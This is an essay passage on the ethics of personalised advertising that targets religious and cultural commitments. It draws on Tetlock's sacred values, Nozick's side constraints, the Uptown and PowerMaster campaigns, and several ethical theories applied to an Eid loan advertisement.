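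Some tastes are so strong that no realistic discount would overcome them, and from outside they look like commitments. A commitment differs from a strong taste in how the person regards a change of mind. If the woman who dislikes grey came to like it, she would have more sofas to choose from. If the Muslim customer stopped objecting to interest, she would have become a worse person by her present standards, because her rule is a judgement about which desires she ought to act on (a strong evaluation, in Taylor's sense). A system that stores her rule as a very large dislike leaves out that judgement.

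### Trades that people refuse to consider

Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied what they call *sacred values*, which a community treats as infinitely important and so refuses to weigh against ordinary goods. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, usually money, while a *tragic trade-off* sets two sacred values against each other, such as the lives of two children.

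In their first experiment, students from American campus political groups judged five ordinary purchases, such as a house, and nine sales that the researchers expected to be taboo, including votes, body parts and the right to adopt an orphan. On a seven-point scale of moral outrage, the taboo sales averaged 4.48 and the ordinary purchases 2.68. The 12 libertarians hardly objected to the taboo sales. That is a small sample, but the result fits the idea that each community has its own list of things money should not buy.

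In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, a hospital manager. In the taboo version, he could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, such as equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, he had only one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would receive it. Some people read that Robert decided quickly and easily, and others that he thought about it for a long time.

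| Robert's decision | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny or the money: saved Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Johnny or the money: kept the money | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny or another boy (average of both choices) | 4.37 | 3.18 |

People thought better of Robert when he hesitated between two children, but worse of him when he hesitated between a child and a budget, even if he saved the child. Tetlock and colleagues use the phrase "To compare is to destroy" to sum up this attitude.

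A system that calculates whether the income from a loan outweighs a customer's religious rule makes the kind of comparison that people held against Robert, even if it usually decides not to show her the loan. The parallel is limited because people were judging a man rather than software, and because almost everyone considers a child's life sacred, while only some people consider a rule against interest sacred. The experiments also describe how people react, not whether they are right to react that way.

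### Raz, Chang and Williams

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1986 that such reactions can be right. He used the word *incommensurable* for values that cannot even be ranked, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* distinguishes several uses of the word, including this one.

Raz's best-known example is friendship. Most people would refuse money to abandon a friend and would resent the suggestion that they might take it. Chang explains in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* that Raz thinks this refusal is part of what friendship is, and that someone without it is incapable of friendship. On this view, a person who would abandon a friend for a million pounds has not put a high value on friendship. Similarly, a customer who would pay interest for a large enough discount has an ordinary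 dislike of paying interest, not a weaker form of the religious rule.

Chang objects that people can refuse to trade a friendship for money without thinking the two incomparable. They may think that friendship is emphatically better. If she is right, engineers might be able to represent a commitment as a very large number.

The disagreement between Raz and Chang matters less for advertising than it may seem to, because it concerns how one person should think about two goods in her own life. An advertising system weighs the shop's income against the customer's rule. Even if the customer could rank her rule against money, she has not agreed to let the shop do it for her and weigh the rule against its own profit.

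Bernard Williams raised a related problem in 1973. He imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons, which he opposes. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job and do more harm, so he should accept if we simply compare the consequences. Williams thought it absurd to ask someone to weigh his deepest convictions as one consideration among others and set them aside whenever they are outweighed. George's convictions are what his life is about, and he would lose his *integrity*, roughly the fit between who he is and what he does, by acting against them.

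Nobody tells the Muslim customer that she ought to take the loan, so in one way she is in a better position than George. But George knows about the calculation and can argue with it, while she sees only its result, an attractive picture of a sofa.

### The objection that people make these trades anyway

Economists can reasonably reply that people trade sacred values constantly. Hospitals do not spend unlimited money on each child, and many Muslims have ordinary mortgages. Tetlock and colleagues themselves note that what a community declares about its values may differ from what its members choose. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often accept a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. A critic could conclude that a commitment is only a strong preference, which people would give up for enough in return but would rather not say so.

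For some customers this is probably true. But a customer who breaks a rule may still be committed to it. The customer who buys the sofa on credit is ashamed that evening, which she would not be if only her taste had changed. In the hospital experiment, people who had merely read about the taboo trade-off were more willing to volunteer for an organ-donation campaign than those who had read about the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*, an attempt to reaffirm the value, although the story about money may also have made donation seem more useful.

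Some exceptions also follow from the commitment itself. For example, some Muslim scholars permit a mortgage with interest for a family that has no other way to get a home. They are weighing one religious concern against another, and the same reasoning would not permit a loan with interest for a larger sofa.

Tetlock's finding about presentation can also support the worry about advertising. If the right wording leads people to set aside a value they would otherwise defend, a system that tests thousands of wordings is likely to find it. For example, the slogan "Spread the cost of family life" makes borrowing at interest sound like household budgeting. A customer who accepts the loan may not have decided that it was worth breaking her rule, because nothing in the advertisement reminded her that the rule applied.

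### A cost and a side constraint

Engineers can include a commitment in a system's objective by subtracting a penalty for breaching it, as some have done for false claims. In 1974, Robert Nozick called a different kind of rule a *side constraint*, which limits what one may do however much one would gain by breaking it. An example with alcohol shows the difference.

Suppose that showing a beer advertisement to a certain viewer is worth v to the system. The viewer abstains from alcohol on religious grounds with probability q, and the penalty for showing the advertisement to such a person is λ. The expected penalty is λq, so the system shows the advertisement when

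v > λq

If λ is £1 and the advertisement is worth 5p, the system stops showing it once q reaches 0.05. If it is worth 50p, the system stops only at 0.50, so it will advertise beer to someone with a 49% chance of being a religious abstainer. The system will show an advertisement worth more than £1 even to someone who is certain to abstain (q = 1). A higher penalty changes these thresholds, but with any finite penalty, the system will still show a sufficiently profitable advertisement to known abstainers.

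The value v also differs between people, since it depends on how likely they are to respond. A man who gave up drinking for his faith last year may be more likely to click on a beer advertisement than someone who has never tasted alcohol. So v may be highest for the people who find the rule hardest to keep.

A strict limit would forbid showing the advertisement to any abstainer. Since the system can never identify abstainers with complete certainty, it would have to either show the advertisement to nobody or allow some rate of error. For example, it could show the beer advertisement only to people for whom q is below 1%, however much the advertisement is worth.

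Among 1,000 people, the earlier classifier found 45 of the 50 who avoid interest and wrongly flagged 95 others. If it did equally well at recognising people who abstain from alcohol, q would be about 0.32 for the 140 people it flags and about 0.006 for the other 860, who would include five abstainers.

| Rule | 5p advertisement: abstainers who see it | 5p advertisement: others who miss it | 50p advertisement: abstainers who see it | 50p advertisement: others who miss it |
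|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of £1 | 5 | 95 | 50 | 0 |
| Penalty of £10 | 0 | 950 | 5 | 95 |
| Show only if q is below 1% | 5 | 95 | 5 | 95 |
| Show only if q is zero | 0 | 950 | 0 | 950 |

With the £1 penalty, the more valuable advertisement reaches all 50 abstainers. With the 1% limit, five see it whatever it is worth.

The 1% limit stays the same when a brewer offers more money, although it resembles a price in that whoever chose 1% instead of 0.1% presumably thought about lost sales. No single penalty would have the same effect, because stopping at 1% would require a penalty of £5 for the less valuable advertisement and £50 for the more valuable one. Criminal courts similarly accept some risk of convicting an innocent person but do not lower the standard of proof when a conviction would be especially useful.

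Nozick also distinguished a side constraint from the goal of minimising violations. A platform with that goal might deliberately show beer adverts to a few hundred probable abstainers, because their reactions would help it recognise and spare thousands of others. A platform bound by a side constraint could not use them this way.

A system that only maximises sales cannot treat a customer's cultural commitment as a limit, though it may leave her alone for years because she never buys. People can impose a limit on the system, but whether they respect her commitment depends on whether they keep that limit once it becomes expensive.

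### Guessing at someone's religion in order to respect it

The penalty and the 1% limit both require an estimate of q, so the system must guess who keeps a religious rule. Making that guess may wrong the person, even when it is meant to protect her.

Tetlock and colleagues studied a similar problem under the name *forbidden base rates*, meaning statistics about a group that may be accurate but that many people think it wrong to use. In one experiment, people played insurance agents and set the price of insuring a house in an area with many fires. According to the company's figures, a fair price was $1,000, compared with $100 in the safest area. Some participants then learned that 70% of the people in the high-risk area were Black, compared with 10% in the safest one. Those with liberal views on race cut their price by $190 on average, and the rest by $22. The fire statistics had not changed,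 so the liberals probably objected to using them against a mostly Black area.

Treating groups differently can burden people, as a higher insurance price does, or might do them a favour, as when they see fewer beer advertisements. *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2025) reports 14 experiments with 9,399 participants, which found that people think it less fair to advertise to a demographic group than to everyone. The researchers expect less objection when belonging to the group really indicates what a person wants, when people can choose whether to belong, and when the company seems to have had little alternative. The 164 business students they surveyed did not see targeting as unfair, so future managers may not anticipate objections.

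By these standards, keeping beer advertisements away from Muslims looks fairly acceptable, because religion is relevant to whether someone drinks. But even if people think the practice is fair, guessing someone's religion can do harm. In the example above, 95 of the 140 people the system flags do not abstain. The platform would also hold something very close to a list of probable Muslims, which it could use to sell them things or be forced to hand to a government. Other people may also notice the change in advertisements. If a young man has converted to Islam without telling his parents, they might guess when the family's tablet stops showing beer and starts showing offers for Ramadan.

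The simplest way to avoid guessing is to ask. The furniture shop could ask every customer whether she wants to see only interest-free offers, which doesn't require her to mention religion. But her answer becomes data. A request to see no alcohol ads, for example, may come from someone who has just stopped drinking, and a brewer would pay to know that. Asking could make the customer easier to exploit unless the shop is allowed to use her answer only to remove offers.

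A platform could instead let people exclude whole categories of products, and treat that choice as final. This comes closest to a true side constraint, because the person sets the limit herself and the system doesn't have to estimate it. However, she has to choose the exclusions, and many people never open their settings. The categories also have to match what she cares about. Excluding "loans" will not remove a sofa sold on credit unless the platform makes shops declare that the price includes interest.

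A platform can limit advertisements by context without any information about the person viewing them. It could refuse beer advertisements in a prayer-time app or next to Ramadan recipes, at little cost to brewers. But this protects the viewer only in those places, and she will still see beer advertisements next to football scores.

The platform could also stop personalising advertisements. It would not have to guess her religion, but shops would waste money on people who will never buy, and she would see more beer advertisements than she does now. Whether that is worse for her depends on what counts as a breach of her commitment. Most religious rules on alcohol forbid drinking, so an abstainer does not break them by seeing an advertisement. Some people still object to seeing one, especially with their children. Many others would consider it a more serious wrong for a system to discover which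 message weakens their resolve and then use it, which cannot be done to a particular person if everyone sees the same advertisements.

For the furniture shop, I think the best combination is to show everyone both ways of paying and let any customer turn off the loan option. Beer has no version that an abstainer could accept, so there is a stronger case for showing beer advertisements only to people who have asked for them, though brewers would lose a large part of their audience.

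### Uptown and PowerMaster

Companies defended targeted products as respect for a group's preferences long before software chose the audience. In December 1989, R.J. Reynolds (1989) announced Uptown, a menthol cigarette that it expected to appeal "most strongly to black smokers". It planned to test-market the cigarette in Philadelphia in February. The company said its research suggested that many Black smokers liked a lighter menthol flavour than its main menthol brand offered, and it compared making the new cigarette to making separate shoes for running and tennis.

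Louis Sullivan, the US health secretary, who is Black, said that the message of R.J. Reynolds's Uptown cigarettes was "more disease, more suffering and more death" for a group that already had more than its share of illness from smoking. According to Multinational Monitor's *Names in the News* (1990), the publisher of *Ebony* and *Jet* then refused the advertising. R.J. Reynolds withdrew the brand in January 1990 and called this "a loss of choice for black smokers". The Los Angeles Times' *When Ads Leave a Bad Aftertaste* (1990), which quotes Sullivan's speech, also credits local protests for the withdrawal.

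In 1991 the Heileman brewery aimed PowerMaster, a malt liquor (a strong kind of beer), at Black Americans. The Los Angeles Times' *Brewery Dumps Marketing Plans for PowerMaster* gives its strength as 5.9% alcohol, compared with 5.5% for most malt liquors and about 3.5% for many regular beers. Critics pointed out that Black Americans were already twice as likely as White Americans to die of chronic liver disease or cirrhosis (Multinational Monitor, 1992). A Chicago priest, Michael Pfleger, threatened a boycott of the company's best-selling malt liquor in at least ten cities.

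The federal alcohol regulator ended the campaign on other grounds. Selling beer on the basis of its strength was illegal, and the regulator decided that the name "PowerMaster" did this. According to Reason's *BATF Out of Hell*, the agency was not supposed to judge whether targeting a group was proper. Because the objection was to the name, the company could easily return with a new one. In 1992 Heileman introduced Colt 45 Premium. The regulator's spokesman described it as the same formula under a new label, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Brewer's Malt Liquor Gets Another Name*. Heileman denied that it was the same product.

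Uptown's withdrawal may not have changed much either. Balbach, Gasior and Barbeau (2003), in *R.J. Reynolds' Targeting of African Americans*, searched the company's documents and magazine advertisements and found that it had targeted Black smokers both before and after Uptown, mostly through other brands. The company's mistake in 1989 may have been to announce what it was doing. If a persuasion system learned to show a menthol brand mainly to Black smokers, there might be no press release or distinctive brand name for anyone to object to.

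### Vulnerable customers and collective responsibility

Both companies complained, or could have complained, of unfair treatment. The Los Angeles Times thought R.J. Reynolds had a point, since all cigarette advertising encourages a deadly habit.

In *Marketing to Inner-City Blacks*, George Brenkert (1998) takes this defence seriously. He concludes that the accusations that Heileman's campaign involved a moral illusion, was insensitive and took unfair advantage of its customers are not clearly justified within the existing market system. Heileman could plausibly say that it had met its own responsibilities. But it was one of many companies selling harmful products to the same people. Brenkert argues that these companies form a group that is responsible for the harm their products do together. This *collective responsibility* is not the sum of the companies' individual responsibilities.

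The argument explains why every company can truthfully say that its own brand makes little difference, even though the neighbourhood ends up with far too much malt liquor. It is less clear what any one company should do, since a brewer that withdraws may just lose its customers to a competitor.

Online advertising makes that problem easier in one respect. The brewers of 1991 had no common manager, but a large online platform runs the auction in which its advertisers compete, so it can count and limit the alcohol advertisements that one person or neighbourhood receives. If the companies that target a group are collectively responsible, the platform is the one best able to act, and it earns money from all the others.

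Survey research in *Ethics and Target Marketing* (Smith and Cooper-Martin, 1997) found that people were uneasy about targeting when the product was harmful or the customers seemed vulnerable. They had concerns about ordinary products as well as "sin" products such as alcohol, and more so when the customers seemed more vulnerable. The study also suggested that some people would respond with boycotts. But *Ethical Decision-Making by Consumers* (Jones and Middleton, 2007) found that people judged only four of 18 targeting strategies unethical when they had to work out from the label how harmful a product was. They could tell alcohol from ordinary products but were much worse at telling more harmful products from less harmful ones. Public disapproval is therefore a poor safeguard when the harm is hard to see, as it often is with loans.

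The word "vulnerable" can also be insulting. Ringold (1995), in *Social Criticisms of Target Marketing*, argues that there is no evidence for treating women and minorities as vulnerable consumers, because they understand advertising and the risks of tobacco and alcohol as well as anyone else. This is a good objection to critics who assume that Black customers are easy to fool. It doesn't answer Sullivan's complaint, which was about how much illness Black Americans already suffered. Persuasion systems can also rely less on such broad categories, because a system that finds lonely or indebted people one at a time can exploit real weaknesses without targeting any minority.

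### Accommodating, invoking and wearing down

Most people who bought Uptown or PowerMaster did not break a rule of their culture by doing so. Other products of the 1990s were closer to the case of the Muslim customer, because their sellers used something a group honoured to market them.

A seller *accommodates* a commitment by changing the offer so that a person can accept it without breaking her rule. The interest-free plan does this, at some cost to the shop. A seller *invokes* a commitment by using it as a reason to buy. According to Race, Racism and the Law's *Tobacco Industry Targeting of the African-American Community*, a Massachusetts distributor sold cigarettes called Menthol X in 1995. They came in red, black and green, the colours of Black liberation, and people associated the X with Malcolm X. He had been a minister of the Nation of Islam, which forbids smoking. Local protests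 forced the cigarettes off the shelves.

R.J. Reynolds also planned a cigarette called Dakota. Shirley Butts, a nurse in North Dakota and a member of the Turtle Mountain Chippewa, objected that the word means "friend". *JAMA*'s *Tobacco Foes Attack Ads Targeting Women Minorities* (1990) reports that she belonged to a group called Dakotans Against Dakota Cigarettes. The company intended the brand for young White women, so the name could offend Native Americans although they were not the target customers.

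Invoking a commitment is not always wrong. A halal butcher has to mention Islam to tell customers what he sells, and the meat helps them keep their dietary rules. But an advertisement for a sofa on interest-bearing credit "for a home worthy of Eid" uses the customer's faith to sell her something that her faith forbids. A reviewer can often tell these cases apart by asking whether the product helps the customer keep the commitment that the advertisement invokes, which is easier than deciding whether a crescent in the picture is a stereotype.

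A seller can also wear down a commitment so gradually that no single advertisement breaks it. The history of menthol cigarettes shows how much marketing can do over several decades. R.J. Reynolds presented itself as responding to Black smokers' preference for menthol. But *The U.S. Federal Menthol Ban* traces that preference to racially targeted marketing from the mid-twentieth century onwards, including sponsorship of Black cultural events and advertisements that made menthol a sign of sophistication and community identity. The preference was a taste rather than a commitment, and nobody can say how many people would have preferred menthol anyway. Still, a company cannot defend its marketing as a response to a preference that such marketing helped to create.

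A system can gain from weakening a customer's commitment if its penalty is based on q. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 90% that the Muslim customer keeps the rule against interest. With a penalty of £1, the expected penalty is 90p, so the system will not show her a loan worth 50p. It can instead show her an interest-free plan with a late fee, then a plan that charges interest after a free year, then a story about a Muslim family and their mortgage. If she clicks on these, its estimate may fall to 30%. The expected penalty is then 30p, so the system shows her the loan. A strict limit on q has the same weakness, although the estimate would have to fall further. A system rewarded for each separate click has no incentive to plan this sequence but might still produce it by chance, whereas one rewarded over months could learn it.

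A limit that the customer sets avoids this if only she can remove it. The system should not treat her clicks as permission to do so. If she changes her mind about interest, as people do about religious rules, she can change the setting.

As a defender of advertising could point out, cultures have always changed through contact with strangers, including merchants, and a commitment that nobody could question would trap the people who hold it. Brenkert's *Marketing, the Ethics of Consumption, and Less-Developed Countries* (1998) compares Western marketers to missionaries who set out to convert other peoples to a life of consumption. The comparison is useful because missionaries usually told people what they wanted them to believe. Believers can examine an open argument that the prohibition on interest covers only exploitative loans, but a system that makes loans feel normal through repeated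 advertisements gives them no claim to examine.

### Who speaks for a group

A company that wants to respect a culture may look for someone to consult, but members of a culture disagree with one another. *Respect and Respectability*, a history of beer marketing to Black Americans after the Second World War, describes how the market researcher Ernest Dichter helped to disprove the idea that Black consumers formed a single market. They cared a great deal about how beer advertisements portrayed them, but people of different classes and generations reacted differently to apparent insults.

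Companies can pay organisations that speak for many people. *Designing a tobacco counter-marketing campaign for African American youth* quotes an industry document proposing programmes that would "ingratiate themselves with the Black community" on behalf of the makers of Kool cigarettes. Philip Morris staff reported that a long list of groups, including the NAACP and the National Urban League, had submitted or would submit statements supporting the company's position. Some of these groups may have had good independent reasons for doing so. But a platform that asks a community organisation to approve its advertising should at least find out who funds it, and should not become a funder itself.

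The company often does not need anyone to speak for the group. The Muslim customer can decide for herself whether to see advertisements for loans, and no scholar or association has to confirm that her rule is correct. But one person's consent cannot settle whether a brewer may put a crescent on its label, because the symbol is shared. A serious objection from people who honour the symbol should usually be enough to stop the brewer, even if others in the group disagree, since it can easily sell its beer with another picture.

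### Respect or exclusion

A shop may stop showing loans to people it believes are Muslim out of consideration for them, but only one of the three customers it labelled "Muslim" in the earlier example objects to ordinary loans with interest. The other two have lost an offer because of their religion, or their father's, and will probably never know. For them, the result is the same as if the lender did not want Muslim customers.

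Sellers in the United States have a long history of avoiding Black customers. *Regulating Target Marketing and Other Race-Based Advertising Practices* (Petty, Harris and colleagues, 2003) describes *redlining*, in which lenders refused mortgages in certain areas whatever the applicant's credit record. It also cites a 1999 study of radio stations with mainly minority audiences. Of the stations that responded, 91% had encountered advertisers with instructions not to buy time on such stations. BMW refused to advertise on them around New York, although research cited in the study found that 46% of the adults there who owned or leased a BMW were Black. Some advertisers relied on beliefs such as "Black people don't eat beef". A mistaken attempt to respect a culture might rely on similar beliefs.

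R.J. Reynolds appealed to the same history when it complained that Black smokers were losing a choice. The complaint is weak, because those smokers could still buy every other brand, and missing a cigarette advertisement matters much less than missing a chance to buy a house. But the company did raise a real problem for its critics, since protecting only Black people from tobacco advertising would suggest that they are less able than others to decide for themselves. Restricting cigarette advertising regardless of audience avoids that suggestion and protects more people.

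Many people benefit from loans, so the reason to stop advertising cigarettes doesn't apply to them. The shop can describe the loan and the interest-free plan to everyone with equal care, and hide the loan from anyone who asks it to. The customer who already has a mortgage can then compare the two, and the one who refuses all interest can have the loan hidden without giving a reason.

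## What ethical theories say about the same advertisement

Eid al-Adha, the Muslim feast of sacrifice, is expensive. Families who can afford it slaughter an animal, usually a sheep, and share the meat. According to Ezzrari, an economist at Morocco's statistics office, the animals cost the average Moroccan household 2,000 dirhams in 2019. The feast took up 29% of a household's yearly meat budget, and 32.6% among the poorest fifth. Only 6.5% of households whose head had no schooling went without a sheep, compared with 17.2% of those whose head had been to university. Journalists toured two livestock markets in Casablanca three days before the feast in May 2026, and Médias24's *Report. Eid al-Adha 2026* (2026) describes prices too high for many families.

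A family in this position has a use for a loan and a deadline. Suppose that a lender, in a country where Muslims are a minority, offers £400 three weeks before the feast. The borrower makes twelve monthly payments of £37 and pays back £444, of which £44 is interest. The lender could advertise the loan in three ways:

- Version A shows everyone the same text: "Borrow £400 for a year. Twelve payments of £37. You repay £444, including £44 interest."
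- Version B goes to people whom software has inferred to be Muslim: "Providing for your family is what faith asks. £400 in time for Eid." The next screen gives the full terms accurately.
- Version C uses the text of Version A but silently withholds it from people inferred to be Muslim.

The lender cannot know whether a particular Muslim thinks the loan is forbidden. The Qur'an prohibits *riba*, usually translated as usury or interest, but jurists disagree about modern banks. Dar al-Ifta, Egypt's office for religious rulings, explains in *Is it lawful to receive bank interests* that some jurists treat a bank deposit as a loan, which makes the interest usury, while others treat it as an investment. Even some who call it usury allow it in cases of necessity. That ruling is about receiving interest, and paying it on a festival loan is probably harder to justify. In Indonesia, the main council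 of Islamic scholars declared interest forbidden in 2004, and Aziz, Maghfiroh and colleagues describe the criticism that followed.

### Letting adults judge for themselves

The lender's simplest defence is that adults can read the terms and decide. Economists call this view *consumer sovereignty*, a term that William Hutt popularised in the 1930s. The seller need only tell the truth and accept a refusal, and the buyer is the final judge of what is good for her. *The TARES Test* (Baker and Martinson, 2001) quotes a legal version of the argument from 1976, in which US Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun wrote that even tasteless advertising tells people who is selling what and at what price, and that a market economy needs well-informed private decisions.

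Version A passes easily. Version B also passes, because its terms are accurate and the reader knows better than the lender what her faith requires. Version C is harder to defend on this view because people cannot judge an offer they never see, although the lender is free to choose its customers.

Consumer sovereignty suits sellers, but there is also a principled case for it. Somebody has to decide whether the rule against interest covers a £44 charge on a festival loan. Jurists disagree, a secular regulator has no authority on the question, and the borrower is the one who will live with the debt and her conscience. Many Muslims have already made similar decisions. Tarbalouti, Kchirid and Elgraa (2013), in *Le comportement du musulman en matière de crédit à intérêt*, report that conventional bank accounts, which they describe as religiously illicit, are more widespread in Muslim countries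 with large populations.

The main difficulty is that the borrower makes her judgement only after software has chosen the moment and the wording. Williams (2017), in *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy*, argues that digital products compete for attention by exploiting psychological biases, and direct people towards goals that may not be their own. Williams compares them to a satnav that takes drivers miles from where they wanted to go. People tolerate such products on their phones, though nobody would keep a satnav like that in a car.

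A defender of consumer sovereignty can answer that the borrower may still stop at the second screen, where she reads the £444 figure, and that people learn from bad purchases. This answer works better for shampoo than for loans, because someone borrows for Eid at most once a year, in a hurry, and may not discover until winter that £37 a month is too much.

### Whether she could agree to be addressed this way

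Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must never treat people merely as means, but always also as ends. Lending at a profit uses the borrower as a means, as all trade does, so the important word is "merely". In 1985 the philosopher Onora O'Neill suggested asking whether the other person could, in principle, consent to what we are doing. A lie fails this test because the victim cannot agree to a plan that works only if she doesn't know about it.

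We can apply the test by supposing that the lender told the customer its whole plan. In Version A, the lender plans to lend her money at a stated price, and the plan works just as well if she knows it. In Version B, the lender would have to say, "We guessed that you are Muslim, and we mention your faith because people like you are then more likely to pay interest." A customer who refuses all interest would immediately become wary, while one who already has an ordinary mortgage might not mind. But the lender does not know which of them it is addressing, and if it is the first, it uses her wish to live by her faith to get her to act against that faith.

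In Version C, the lender decides for the customer and gives her no chance to object. Kant thought that a government that treats its subjects like children is the worst despotism imaginable. A lender has much less power than a government, so this is a smaller wrong. It would not be wrong if she had asked not to see loans.

Critics of Kant have long complained that the result depends on how one describes the plan. The lender could say that Version B wishes Muslim customers a happy Eid and reminds them that it lends money, and almost anyone could agree to that. The best reply is that the description must explain why the lender chose Version B over Version A. Suppose 2% of Muslims who see Version A take the loan, compared with 5% of those who see Version B. The extra borrowers responded either to the line about faith or to the price appearing only on the second screen. An honest description has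 to mention whichever feature made the difference, and the lender could identify it by comparing several versions.

### Counting gains and losses

A consequentialist judges the advertisement by its results for everyone, including the lender. Among 1,000 Muslims, at the response rates above, 20 borrow under Version A. Suppose 16 of them gain the equivalent of £50 each, because they would otherwise have missed the feast or used a more expensive lender, and four end up worse off. Under Version B, suppose 26 of the 50 who borrow gain the same amount each and 24 end up worse off, some because of the repayments and others because they are ashamed of having paid interest. Under Version C, none borrow. The lender makes £10 on each loan.

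If *x* is the average loss to an unhappy borrower, the total for Version A is 16 × £50 + 20 × £10 − 4*x*, or £1,000 − 4*x*. For Version B it is £1,800 − 24*x*.

| Average loss to an unhappy borrower | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £920 | £1,320 | £0 |
| £40 | £840 | £840 | £0 |
| £100 | £600 | −£600 | £0 |

The figures are invented, but they show that the verdict on Version B depends on how much borrowers regret the loan, which lenders rarely measure. Version C comes last unless the losses are large, because it keeps the loan from 16 people who would have gained from it.

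The table also leaves out trust. Baker and Martinson adopt the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that trust is a social good which deception wears away. If Version B makes Muslims suspicious of every company that wishes them a happy Eid, honest companies suffer too. With an average loss of £20, Version B leads Version A by £400, but a loss of trust worth 50p to each of the 1,000 recipients would cost £500 and put Version A ahead. The lender has little reason to care, because most of that £500 falls on other people.

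One objection goes deeper than the shortage of data. An advertisement that made borrowers less ashamed would reduce *x* and so improve its own score. If Version B persuaded people that the rule against interest did not matter, it could come out best precisely because it had changed their values. (Some people would also refuse to put a price on the shame at all, for the reasons given in the previous section.)

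Many consequentialists would reply that we should judge general rules, since sellers are bad at estimating the harm they do. A rule against using someone's faith to sell what that faith forbids would prevent many bad loans and probably few good ones, because Version A would still be available. The rule is sensible, but it removes much of the difference between consequentialism and the views that prohibit Version B outright.

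### The TARES test and the character of the persuader

Virtue ethics begins with the person who acts. A good copywriter is honest and cares about her readers, and her motives matter as well as her words. Baker and Martinson combined this idea with duties to the audience in the TARES test, which is meant for advertising and public relations practitioners. They argue that sales are only an immediate aim, and that the final aim of ethical persuasion must be respect for the person it addresses. The verdicts below apply the test's five principles, whose initials form its name, to the loan.

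| Principle | What it asks of the persuader | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Give people the information they need, and do not mislead them with accurate words | Met | Doubtful, since the line suggests that faith supports the loan | Nothing false, but some people miss an offer |
| Authenticity | Believe in the product, and be willing to recommend it to people one loves | Depends on the lender | Not met if the line is there only because it sells | Met if the concern is sincere |
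| Respect | Treat people as able to reflect and choose | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Equity | Do not exploit superior knowledge or a weaker person | Mostly met | Not met | Not met |
| Social responsibility | Consider harm to the public and to particular groups | Depends on how borrowers fare | Not met | Fewer bad loans, but unequal treatment |

Truthfulness here requires more than literal accuracy. Baker and Martinson give the example of Profile bread, whose makers implied that it had fewer calories than other breads. The bread had the same number per ounce but was sliced thinner. Version B is similar because every figure is correct, but the overall impression still misleads many readers.

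Baker and Martinson supply questions for each principle, and a copywriter could pick the convenient ones. Under respect, they ask whether a message appeals to people's decency and higher inclinations, and whether it helps people to reflect. Version B does well on the first question, since it appeals to generosity and faith, but badly on the second. Baker and Martinson accept that their principles can conflict and that judgement must then decide. In Version C, for example, a lender who honestly believes that interest will harm Muslim customers has a reason to withhold the offer, but equity and respect require telling them about it.

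*Assessing the TARES as an Ethical Model for Antismoking Ads*, by Lee and Cheng, applied the test to 826 television advertisements, which generally scored well. Outsiders can therefore use the test, though they must guess from the message whether the persuader is sincere. Most people share the aim of antismoking campaigns, so these high scores are not evidence of how well the test would separate Version A from Version B.

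Baker and Martinson do not trust the persuader's conscience alone. Following Bok, they ask whether he could defend the message in public to a representative audience. This gives them an answer to a critic who says the test is too easy on sincere people. A devout copywriter who believes that feeding one's family at Eid justifies paying interest could write Version B with a clear conscience and show it to his sister. But he would also have to defend it to Muslims who reject all interest. He might tell them that some scholars allow interest in cases of need, but Muslim jurists generally expect the sacrifice only of people who can afford it. If he put both facts in the advertisement, readers could weigh his view for themselves, but it would no longer be Version B.

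### Being addressed as a member of a group

Charles Taylor argued in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people form their identities partly through how others see them, so a demeaning or distorted picture can harm them. In the same year, Axel Honneth distinguished three kinds of recognition that people need: care from those close to them, respect as people with equal rights, and esteem for what they contribute. A lender can hardly owe its customers care, but it may owe them respect and esteem.

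Version A gives everyone equal respect. Taylor might still find it incomplete, since treating everyone alike suits people who accept interest and offers nothing to those who refuse it. Version B seems to show Muslims esteem, but the company has ignored Eid for years and now addresses them warmly to sell them something that many of them believe is wrong. Version C denies people equal respect because of a guess about their religion. Even if the lender means to honour their rule against interest, they never learn of it, so the recognition does nothing for them.

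Jafari and Sandıkcı (2015), in *‘Islamic’ Consumers, Markets, and Marketing*, point out that members of a group may feel marginal when companies make nothing for them, but that products aimed at them can also encourage stereotypes. In 2009 and 2010, Domino's Pizza tried a halal-only menu in Britain, but withdrew it after other customers complained that they wanted their pepperoni back.

Muslims are divided about being a target market. In Fayaz's master's dissertation, *The Branded Muslim Woman*, a woman called Raidha likes seeing Muslim women in advertisements but also feels that she is looking at "a branded Muslim woman". Suerdem (2013) warns in *Yes my name is Ahmet, but please don't target me* that selling Muslims an Islamic identity can exclude those who do not fit it.

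This is a serious problem for theories of recognition, because somebody has to describe a group in order to recognise it. Kwame Anthony Appiah raised the problem in a 1994 reply to Taylor, worrying that recognition would give people a script for how a proper member behaves. Version B contains such a script, in which a good Muslim borrows to provide for the family.

Nancy Fraser asks whether people can take part in social life as equals, and does not require anyone to affirm a group's identity. Her work suggests that the lender need not describe Muslims at all. It could instead offer everyone an interest-free plan alongside the loan, so that people who refuse interest can also spread the cost of a feast.

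### Power and the duty of loyalty

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a person is unfree when somebody else can interfere in her choices at will, even if that person never does. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. Pettit counts manipulation as interference, so the lender uses this power in Version B. In Version C, the lender resembles the kind master because it may mean well but answers to nobody for the decision. Even under Version A, the lender could switch to Version B tomorrow if it has bought the same data.

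The theory is therefore concerned less with the wording than with whether the customer can find out which group the software has put her in, correct it, and complain to someone outside the company.

Pettit's followers can accept that it is excessive to compare a small lender in a competitive market with a slave owner, since anyone can ignore its advertisement and borrow elsewhere. The comparison is less excessive for a large platform that decides which lenders' offers a person sees. If Version C hides a fairly priced loan from her, she may never hear of it and go to a moneylender who charges three times as much.

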